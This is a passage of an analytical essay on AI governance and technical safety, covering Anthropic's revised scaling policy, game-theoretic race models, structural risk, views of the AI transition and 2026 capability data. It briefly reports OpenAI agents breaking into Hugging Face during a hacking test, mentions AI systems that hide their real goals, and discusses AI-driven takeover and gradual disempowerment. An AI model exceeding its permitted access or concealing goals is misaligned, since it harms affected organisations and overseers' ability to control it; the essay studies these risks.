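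In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also kept its existing protections. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably, because they would rather a company were honest about its constraints than maintain a promise it would not follow.

The rewrite came almost two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent it. Anthropic covers its duties under the law in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. California can sue if Anthropic fails to follow that framework, but the company remains largely free to change the promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version of the year. Some of the revisions tightened it, including one in April that let the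 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, request outside review of the risk reports. Anthropic presents the policy as a way to deal with risks that do not exist yet but could emerge rapidly. That is a fair reason to revise it often, but frequent revision also makes the policy hard for anyone else to rely on.

### Whether only enforceable law is governance

The rewrite gives critics good reason to argue that only enforceable law counts as governance. A company is hardly bound by a rule it can withdraw when following it becomes expensive. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. If people call this governance, legislators may conclude that they don't need to act.

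But the critic's definition produces odd results. Suppose a company in 2025 required a set of tests before releasing any model, and kept that rule in the framework it published under SB 53. On the critic's view, the rule became governance on 1 January 2026, although staff had followed the same procedure the day before. Researchers using this definition would also leave out the company frameworks that legislators borrowed from.

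Enforceability comes in degrees, too. A company that publicly promises safeguards and secretly omits them may be deceiving its customers under US consumer law, even if no statute required the promise. Legislators can weaken a statute before it takes effect, as New York's did, but they have to do so by a public vote, while a board can change a company's policy in private and announce it afterwards. So law probably governs more reliably than a promise, though a promise can still govern to some extent.

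How far a company's own policy governs it depends on whether the company acts differently because of the policy, and the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic put its level 3 protections in place in May 2025, before any statute on frontier models required them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, has emphasised how much effort the protections took. However, that is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy. Even before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely to keep it.

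## How governance differs from technical safety

Technical AI safety is the research and engineering that make AI systems behave as intended and keep them from causing harm. AI governance concerns who decides what to build, what incentives those people face, and whom the systems serve. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose despite its developer's efforts to prevent this, engineers have a safety problem to fix. The governance questions are whether the developer should have released the chatbot and who should compensate the patient's family.

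The same incident usually raises both technical and governance questions, which makes it hard to see how much each field contributes to a good outcome. One way to find out is to imagine that people had completely solved one problem and ask what would remain.

### If researchers solved alignment tomorrow

If researchers published a complete solution to alignment, anyone who trained an AI system could make it reliably pursue the goals of its principals, the people or organisations it acts for.

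Developers would still have to use the method. If it had no drawbacks, nearly all of them probably would, since few people want a system that ignores its instructions. If it delayed a release by six months, some might skip it. Uber had a technical fix but wasn't using it in 2018, when one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) explains that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

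A technical solution also wouldn't settle whose intentions a system should follow. A hospital, an insurer and a patient may want different things from the same software. The stakes would be far higher with a superintelligent system, because whoever controlled it might control much else. Dafoe wrote in 2020 that the developer of such a system would have to decide how to organise control over it and share its benefits, a problem he called "constitution design".

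Misuse could even become easier, since a system would follow a fraudster's instructions more reliably. Developers could train their systems to refuse them, but anyone who got a copy of a model could use the published method to align it with other goals.

Power might also become more concentrated. Dafoe points out in his 2022 chapter that autonomous weapons would let commanders carry out orders without relying on officers who might object, for example to shooting civilians. Perfect alignment would make this worse, because the weapons would carry out every order. People could also gradually lose influence as obedient systems took over work that employers and governments now need people to do.

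States could still go to war even if every AI system involved worked exactly as its owner wanted. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the worry that AI could process sensor data well enough to locate missiles and submarines that were previously safe. A state that feared losing its weapons might then escalate first in a crisis.

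Still, a solution would make governance much easier. Regulators could require a known method instead of judging each developer's argument that its system is safe. Rival states would have less reason to fear each other's accidents, so negotiators could focus on misuse and the balance of power. Inspectors could use AI to examine companies without worrying that the AI had goals of its own. An AI system would also be much less likely to take control against everyone's wishes, which is the scenario that worries many longtermists most.

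Some people use "alignment" in a more ambitious sense, to mean making AI act in the interests of humanity as a whole. Alignment in this sense would rule out misuse by definition. But before engineers could finish the technical work, they would have to settle the political question of what those interests are and how to weigh them when they conflict.

### Perfect governance without alignment

Suppose that every relevant institution makes good decisions about AI and can enforce them, but nobody knows how to align a highly capable system. The institutions could ban anyone from building one. They could allow narrower systems, such as software that reads X-rays, withdraw any existing system that had become too dangerous, and pay for research until someone found a solution. If nobody ever did, humanity would go without the cures and inventions that more capable systems might have produced.

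The institutions would also need technical knowledge to decide where to stop. Without reliable tests of what a system can do, they would have to either set the limit far below the point of danger, and give up many harmless systems, or risk allowing a dangerous one.

Perfect institutions could avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI by waiting, but a perfect alignment method could not stop a dictator from using it. This lends some support to Dafoe's claim that good institutions are nearly sufficient for addressing the risks, if doing without a technology counts as addressing its risks. But real institutions can probably slow development only somewhat and for a limited time. The less time they provide, the more the outcome depends on how quickly engineers solve the technical problem.

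### Misuse, accident and structural risk

In 2019, most analysts sorted the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* is the unethical use of AI by a person, such as faking a voice to deceive a bank's customers. An *accident* happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories lead people to focus on the last step before the harm, and so to look for remedies aimed at a single culprit or faulty system.

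Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding *structural risk* to the categories of accident and misuse. It arises when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives in harmful ways. Their example is the railways in 1914. On one well-known account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

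In his 2020 essay, Dafoe gives the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. He argues that it is hard to blame any one person or group for these effects, or to find a moment just before the harm when somebody could have prevented it. His argument is convincing for urban sprawl, which followed from millions of ordinary decisions about where to live, but less so for climate change, since some oil companies understood the danger decades ago and publicly cast doubt on it.

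The categories overlap. The Uber crash was an accident, but it also had a structural cause, because pressure inside the company and from competitors encouraged engineers to take risks. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, anyone who reserves the term "structural risk" for cases where structural causes are especially important should accept that its boundaries will be vague.

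Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* read it as arguing that negligent disasters are not accidents. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the term that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. He has a point, and a company could try to avoid blame by describing its own carelessness as a structural problem.

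It therefore seems better to ask in every case whether anyone meant harm, whether a system failed, and what pressures made either more likely. Technical safety research mainly prevents failures, though it can also make misuse harder. Changing the pressures is mostly a job for governance. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. Between countries, no authority can impose a solution. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said he expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. If officials elsewhere reason the same way, countries' fear of each other may be enough to lead them to adopt the weapons.

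### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such rivalry could lead developers to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

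The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same level of safety, each wins half the time. A team that reduces its safety by one percentage point wins about one point more often, and each extra win is worth *s* to it. But it also adds a one-point risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is ½, so the chance of disaster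 is 50%. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

Each team in this example therefore has a 25% chance of building a successful system. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had a 50% chance. Both would gain from an agreement to be careful, but each would be tempted to break it, so they would need a way to enforce it.

The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. The leading team then takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it. With maximum enmity, its safety level equals its lead, so a team that is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% risk of disaster. Two teams' capabilities, picked at random between 0 and 1, differ by a third on average, so the overall risk is about 67%. The risk is the same if each team knows only its own capability. The table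 applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and three others.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk falls when teams dislike each other less and when capability matters more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own.

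That finding depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or sharply reduce their precautions if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

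These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team that takes no precautions will certainly cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows a team down. Carmakers, by contrast, advertise safety because customers will pay for it. The model applies only to precautions that don't help a developer win, and these matter most when an accident would mainly harm outsiders. If researchers published an alignment method that didn't slow teams down, every team in the model would choose complete safety, however much it disliked the others.

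### The 33% estimate

In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe tried to estimate how much risk rational leaders would accept in a race between great powers. He compared the race to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Here the bids are risks of nuclear war. He cited a textbook result that each of two bidders pays, on average, a third of the prize's expected value. He then imagined a leader who prefers winning to the status quo as strongly as the status quo to nuclear war. He concluded that such a leader should be "willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war".

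The figure of a third is correct for one kind of auction, but it is an average, and "up to" makes it sound like a limit. Suppose each side's private value for the prize, *v*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Sides with higher values bid more, so a side with value *v* wins with probability *v*. If it bid as though its value were higher by a small amount *d*, its expected winnings would rise by about *v* × *d*. In equilibrium its payment must rise by the same amount, or it would bid more. Adding up these increases from zero gives a bid of *v*²/2.

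The average bid is then 1/6, a third of the average value of ½. But a side that values the prize at 1 bids ½, which by Dafoe's conversion means its leader would accept a 50% chance of nuclear war.

Average spending is also higher if both sides value the prize equally and know it. No fixed bid is stable, because the other side could always bid slightly more. Each side therefore bids a random amount between zero and the prize's full value. On average, each spends half the prize's value, and together they spend all of it. Dafoe also cites a finding that two-player contests waste 50% of the prize. That figure usually refers to both sides' combined spending in a contest where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, so each side spends a quarter of the prize's value.

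The larger problem is that the auction uses money to stand for risk. A losing bid costs only the bidder, whereas a nuclear war would destroy both sides, whichever of them took the risk that caused it. The auction still illustrates Dafoe's more general point that rational leaders might knowingly accept an enormous risk if the prize seemed large enough. He thought a real race could be much worse than the model. Leaders would be playing for the first time, might care about honour, and might each believe their own side was the more careful. Each would then see the other as reckless and take more risks in response.

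### Whether rivals would slow down unaided

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

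In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms always race. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria, so what the firms do depends on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

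The danger depends only on the firm in front, so if a rival is determined to race, a firm that stops loses profit without making anyone safer. But a firm that is ahead does reduce the danger by stopping, and it prefers to stop if the risk is high enough.

Firms can accept a level of risk that would alarm everyone else. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and 5% if they paced, and the yearly risk of disaster stays constant while they race. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that two evenly matched firms earn more if both race than if both pace, unless that risk exceeds 5%. A 4% risk would not stop them, although it adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade. In the model, the firms accept this because they consider only their own lost profits. They would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to the public.

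Faster safety research makes developers more likely to pace themselves, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as developers can. Progress in safety research alone may therefore not stop developers from outrunning it.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but teams in their older model choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch for cheating and react to it. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so the newer model is probably the better guide to whether transparency helps.

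Other researchers disagree about whether fear of catastrophe restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it doesn't, because a catastrophe that would hit both sides equally cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second, however large it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a model of two countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

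Much of the disagreement is about whether one side can lower the total risk by holding back. It can if it is well ahead or if its rival would slow down in response, but not if the rival is equally advanced and will build the same system next month regardless. Governance could change which of these situations developers are in, for instance by making it easier to see whether a rival has slowed down.

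### Where the two fields meet

Dafoe described technical safety and managing competition as sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They are substitutes when success in one reduces the need for the other. If developers are not racing, safety researchers have more time, and if making systems safe takes little extra time or money, racing does less harm. They are complements when progress in one makes work in the other more useful. For example, a technical method for checking what a rival has built could make an international agreement possible.

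The fields also share what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, relies on an agent, such as its managers, who know more and may want something else. Dafoe's examples include the executives of Enron, who used complex accounting to hide the company's real finances, and the American military chiefs President Kennedy struggled with during the Cuban missile crisis. Societies have developed partial remedies, including audits, disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers. In 2022 Dafoe thought AI researchers were doing almost all the work on alignment and could learn from people who study such institutions.

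The comparison has limits, which he partly acknowledges. An advanced AI system might be far more intelligent than its principal, who might not know what questions to ask. Many of the remedies also rely on agents fearing prison or valuing their reputation, and nobody knows whether either concern would deter a machine. But engineers can inspect and retrain an AI system in ways that a board can't with a chief executive.

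*Technical AI governance* lies between the two fields. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It can identify where governance is needed, for example by tracking how realistic fake videos have become, and better inform officials' choices between measures. It can also make new measures possible, such as thorough audits by outsiders who never see a model's inner workings.

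Reuel and colleagues classify the work by the activity it supports and the target of that activity. The main activities are assessing, gaining access to, verifying and securing data, computing power, models, and systems in use. For example, an engineer might look for a way to prove where a chip is located, or to tell whether a data centre is training a large model. Two other categories are turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the industry as a whole.

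Governance has a practical need for technical research, because politicians sometimes endorse tools that may not work. Several governments have promoted watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as made by AI, but Reuel and colleagues doubt that current methods can achieve what policymakers want. According to Fudenberg and Koh, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in a 2026 open letter to back international work on the tools that a slowdown in AI development would require. Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy suggests that tools for revealing what companies have built but not yet released would be especially valuable.

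Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, unless it also supports governance. The same engineering can belong to either field, so the purpose of the work distinguishes the fields more reliably than the techniques do. Reuel and colleagues include, for example, methods that stop people from modifying a model for harmful purposes. A safety researcher could reasonably call those methods safety work, but a regulator might need them before allowing a company to publish a model for anyone to download. Similarly, engineers use tests for dangerous abilities to improve a model, and regulators use them to decide whether to permit it.

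Better tools can also be misused. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring what private developers do with advanced chips could also let governments spy on legitimate users. They say that solving all the open problems they list would not solve AI governance, since someone would still have to decide who may use the tools and against whom.

The names of public bodies rarely distinguish safety from governance. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test models, which is technical work, and also advise the government on policy. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers malfunctions and misuse, but also AI's effects on jobs and the industry's concentration in a few companies and countries. In titles like these, "AI safety" roughly means preventing harm from AI by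 any means, so it includes much of what Dafoe calls governance.

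## What the transition is, and whether it can be steered

Dafoe's definition refers to a "transition to a world with advanced AI systems", and he measured "advanced" against the systems of 2020. By that measure, advanced AI is already here, because today's systems are more capable and more dangerous. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, wrote plausible paragraphs but could not reliably carry out a task with many steps. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

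If the transition ended when such systems appeared, the field would already have lost its subject. One way to keep the definition is to emphasise the words "a world with". On this reading, the transition lasts until institutions, firms and habits have adapted to advanced AI, and it has barely begun. Such adaptation can be slow. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories took about four decades to reorganise around electric motors.

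The other way is to raise the threshold from advanced to transformative AI, as Flynn did in brackets in 2017. Dafoe often seems to have something like this in mind. On his personal page, he says there is a "non-trivial chance" that developments within two decades will transform society, the economy and international relations. The higher threshold gives the transition a clearer endpoint, though people may recognise only in hindsight that they have reached it.

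The first reading is more useful, because it lets people study a transition they are living through without first agreeing on a forecast. But a transition defined this way has no obvious end, since societies may never finish adapting to AI if it keeps improving.

### Three perspectives on advanced AI

Which decisions matter most during the transition depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like. In 2020 Dafoe described three perspectives on this. The *superintelligence perspective* focuses on a machine agent far more capable than any human. This perspective is most useful if AI improves very quickly, for example by redesigning itself. In that case, the few groups most likely to build such a machine make the decisions that matter most, and the priority is to help them have a careful culture, safety expertise and secure infrastructure.

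In the *AI ecology perspective*, the world would contain many AI systems, some resembling agents and others resembling services or corporations. Dafoe takes examples from two writers. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, machine minds displace biological humans from the economy, and no single event marks the change. Eric Drexler expects many services, each superhuman at a narrow job, and thinks people could build these more safely than one general agent.

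The third perspective treats AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. On this view, even mundane AI could make surveillance cheaper, shift military power or reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts held a similar view. On both the second and third perspectives, risk is spread over many scenarios and existing social systems help determine the outcome, so a competition regulator or a defence ministry might matter as much as an AI laboratory.

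People who worry mainly about extinction tend to favour the superintelligence perspective, because it describes a specific way for humans to lose all power. Dafoe argued that they should also care about indirect causes, which he called existential risk factors. Policies that reduce smoking can prevent more cancer deaths than investment in chemotherapy. Similarly, if social media left democracies less able to deliberate, they would be less able to handle a dangerous AI system.

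In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe replaced the three perspectives with three "lenses", which treat AI as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. Each is roughly a special case of the one before. Intelligence technologies include anything that helps a person or organization solve cognitive problems, such as markets, bureaucracies and a monarch's chief adviser. Superintelligence is then an extreme case of something familiar, so historians can say something about it. The comparison could also mislead, because a superintelligence might copy itself within hours, which no bureaucracy has been able to do.

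### A sudden, gradual or ordinary transition

Writers since Dafoe have developed each perspective into a view of how the transition will unfold. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for a fast transition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In an intelligence explosion, AI takes over much of research, including research on AI, and technology advances far faster than before. They expect this to bring "grand challenges", such as new weapons of mass destruction, faster than human institutions can respond.

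MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't just align the first superintelligence and leave every other problem to it. They accept that it could solve some of the problems, but others will arrive before it does, and some solutions work only if people begin early. They give the example of an agreement to share power after AI matches human abilities. Rivals have more reason to sign such an agreement while none of them knows who will win, because a rival that is clearly ahead has little reason to give anything away.

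Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control without an intelligence explosion or an AI that seeks power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

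AI could end firms' and states' dependence on people. Firms that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that didn't. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would speed up automation. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens might notice, but by then the companies could use their profits to influence both the law and public opinion. People might lose influence but stay rich for a while, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems used more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

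Dafoe had already described the more general danger of *value erosion*, in which competitors give up what they value to keep pace. Critics object that people have become richer and freer over two centuries of fierce competition. Dafoe replies that industrial machines made human labour more productive, and knowledge economies rewarded educated, free workers. If AI replaces labour instead of complementing it, competition may no longer favour freedom.

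*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This assumption matters because if progress stalled while AI still needed skilled people to work with it, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. But Kulveit and colleagues aim to show what would follow if machines could do nearly everything, and a stall would only postpone that question.

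Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that there is a special transition to manage. They use "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They expect AI to have great effects, but over decades. They want governments to build resilience against many kinds of harm instead of planning around a superintelligence. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so they disagree with Dafoe's third perspective less than their title suggests.

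Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan separates four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. Then a company uses it to make a product, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the product early, perhaps to build simple apps for themselves, and society adapts around it later. Each stage takes time, and a high test score for the method doesn't show that the product is useful.

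The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually, at least at first, and still be unlike anything before it. That is logically correct. People can infer from a slow start how much time they have, but very little about where the change will end. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, notes that the argument that AI is normal technology also gives no reason to oppose laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

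### Measurements from 2026

Measurements of AI's abilities best support those who expect fast change. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a length of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

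By May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software, where a computer can check the answer. A model that succeeds half the time is also far less reliable than a firm would need to leave it unsupervised.

An intelligence explosion would require AI to do AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favorable result from an outside test, in which AI agents worked on questions from two unpublished papers.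 The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

General measures of AI capability don't seem to be rising faster, as they should be if AI were already greatly speeding up its own development. The best score on the research group Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is roughly 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since September 2024. This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because models released in September probably benefited little from research that AI led in August.

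Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than developers have improved it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

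Software development shows the gap between working faster and producing more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

MacAskill and Moorhouse could still be right if the wider economy adopts AI slowly, because an intelligence explosion could begin in a handful of AI companies, which adopt their own products immediately. Kulveit and colleagues could still be right if the job market is healthy, because they include a simplified model in which wages first rise and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. In an August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers. But employment of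 people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, which could be an early sign of widespread displacement.

Forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence differ by almost two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave October 2032 in July. Definitions explain some of the difference, since the institute requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Both dates are for a capability, while the dispute is largely about how long society will take to change afterwards.

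### Whether competition decides

Navigating the transition to advanced AI means choosing a course, but *technological determinism* doubts that anyone chooses the course of technology. This view had prominent defenders from the 1960s to the 1980s. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Dafoe described how scholars such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner wrote about technology as an autonomous force that carried people along. Later historians and sociologists studied how particular inventions developed, and found people with competing interests who could have built something else. By the time Dafoe began his doctorate, scholars in these fields treated determinism as a position that nobody serious held.

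Dafoe thinks both groups were partly right, because they looked at different scales. Researchers who study a single workshop see people making choices, while those who study centuries see trends that no individual controls, such as the steady growth in the energy that civilisations use. He compares someone who spots such a trend to a person who notices that the sea rises when the moon is overhead. Experts on wind and ripples would be wrong to dismiss that pattern just because nobody had explained it yet.

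Dafoe's own explanation, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, is competition. A new technology makes a new way of living possible, and at first any group may ignore it. Once one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually copy that group or lose land, money or people to it. An earlier writer had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

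Wars are rare, so the pressure works mostly through anticipation. Leaders adopt weapons because they imagine losing a war without them. This makes the theory hard to refute. If a government modernises when no enemy is near, Dafoe can say that it had internalised the threat, while a critic can say that it believed in national greatness. Dafoe accepts that this is a methodological problem.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that the structure of world politics affects how strongly states compete, and so how willing leaders are to adopt technology faster. If they are right, governments could gain more freedom to choose by making the world less threatening. Military pressure may also build slowly. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that general purpose technologies affect military power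 broadly but after long delays.

The theory leaves people some choice over the order in which technologies arrive. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. Safety researchers similarly hope to have their methods ready before AI becomes dangerous. To steer any technology this way, someone must find two practical paths, foresee where each leads, and pick one that others were not going to take anyway. Dafoe thinks all of this is hard; an investor who could reliably identify even one practical path would make a fortune.

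Commercial incentives can also reduce the difference an effort makes. People worried about AI safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without safety researchers, companies might still have developed it about two years later, because they needed something like it to sell chatbots. He still considers safety research a very good investment, but would direct it to problems that the market won't solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their real goals.

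### Cases of restraint

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. Japan largely stopped developing firearms for war for about two centuries. Dafoe says the country lost the technology, but this goes too far, since villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could from the West.

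Both sides can use this case. A society rejected a powerful weapon for generations. But the sea protected that society, as Dafoe's interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out, and a stronger power forced it to reverse its choice.

Competition doesn't explain everything that happened next. Japan and Qing China both faced Western powers, but Japan succeeded in modernising its state and China failed, which is the starting point of *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025). Military pressure can punish a government that doesn't adapt, but it can't make the government adapt well or in time.

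Dafoe also cites Britain's small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited the country's tradition of local democracy. Dafoe says Britain kept them until the Second World War made the cost too high. But in 1926, during peacetime, Parliament had already set up a board to build a national grid, so the example fits economic pressure better than military pressure.

*No True Scotland* describes surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies and argues that there are more practical paths than people naively assume. The essay admits that readers may doubt how much they can learn from such cases about the modern world, where ideas and armies travel faster.

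Modern societies do sometimes hold back from a technology. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 although they still worked. Neither choice exposed a country to conquest, and Germany could buy electricity from its neighbours. These cases fit the theory of competition, which predicts that restraint will fail only where those who hold back would lose a lot. Many governments and companies believe they would lose a great deal by holding back on AI.

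### The calls to pace AI in 2026

In 2026, the computer scientists' open letter called for preparing for a slowdown, as did Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate.

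Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Inviting evaluators in may make a company more careful, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

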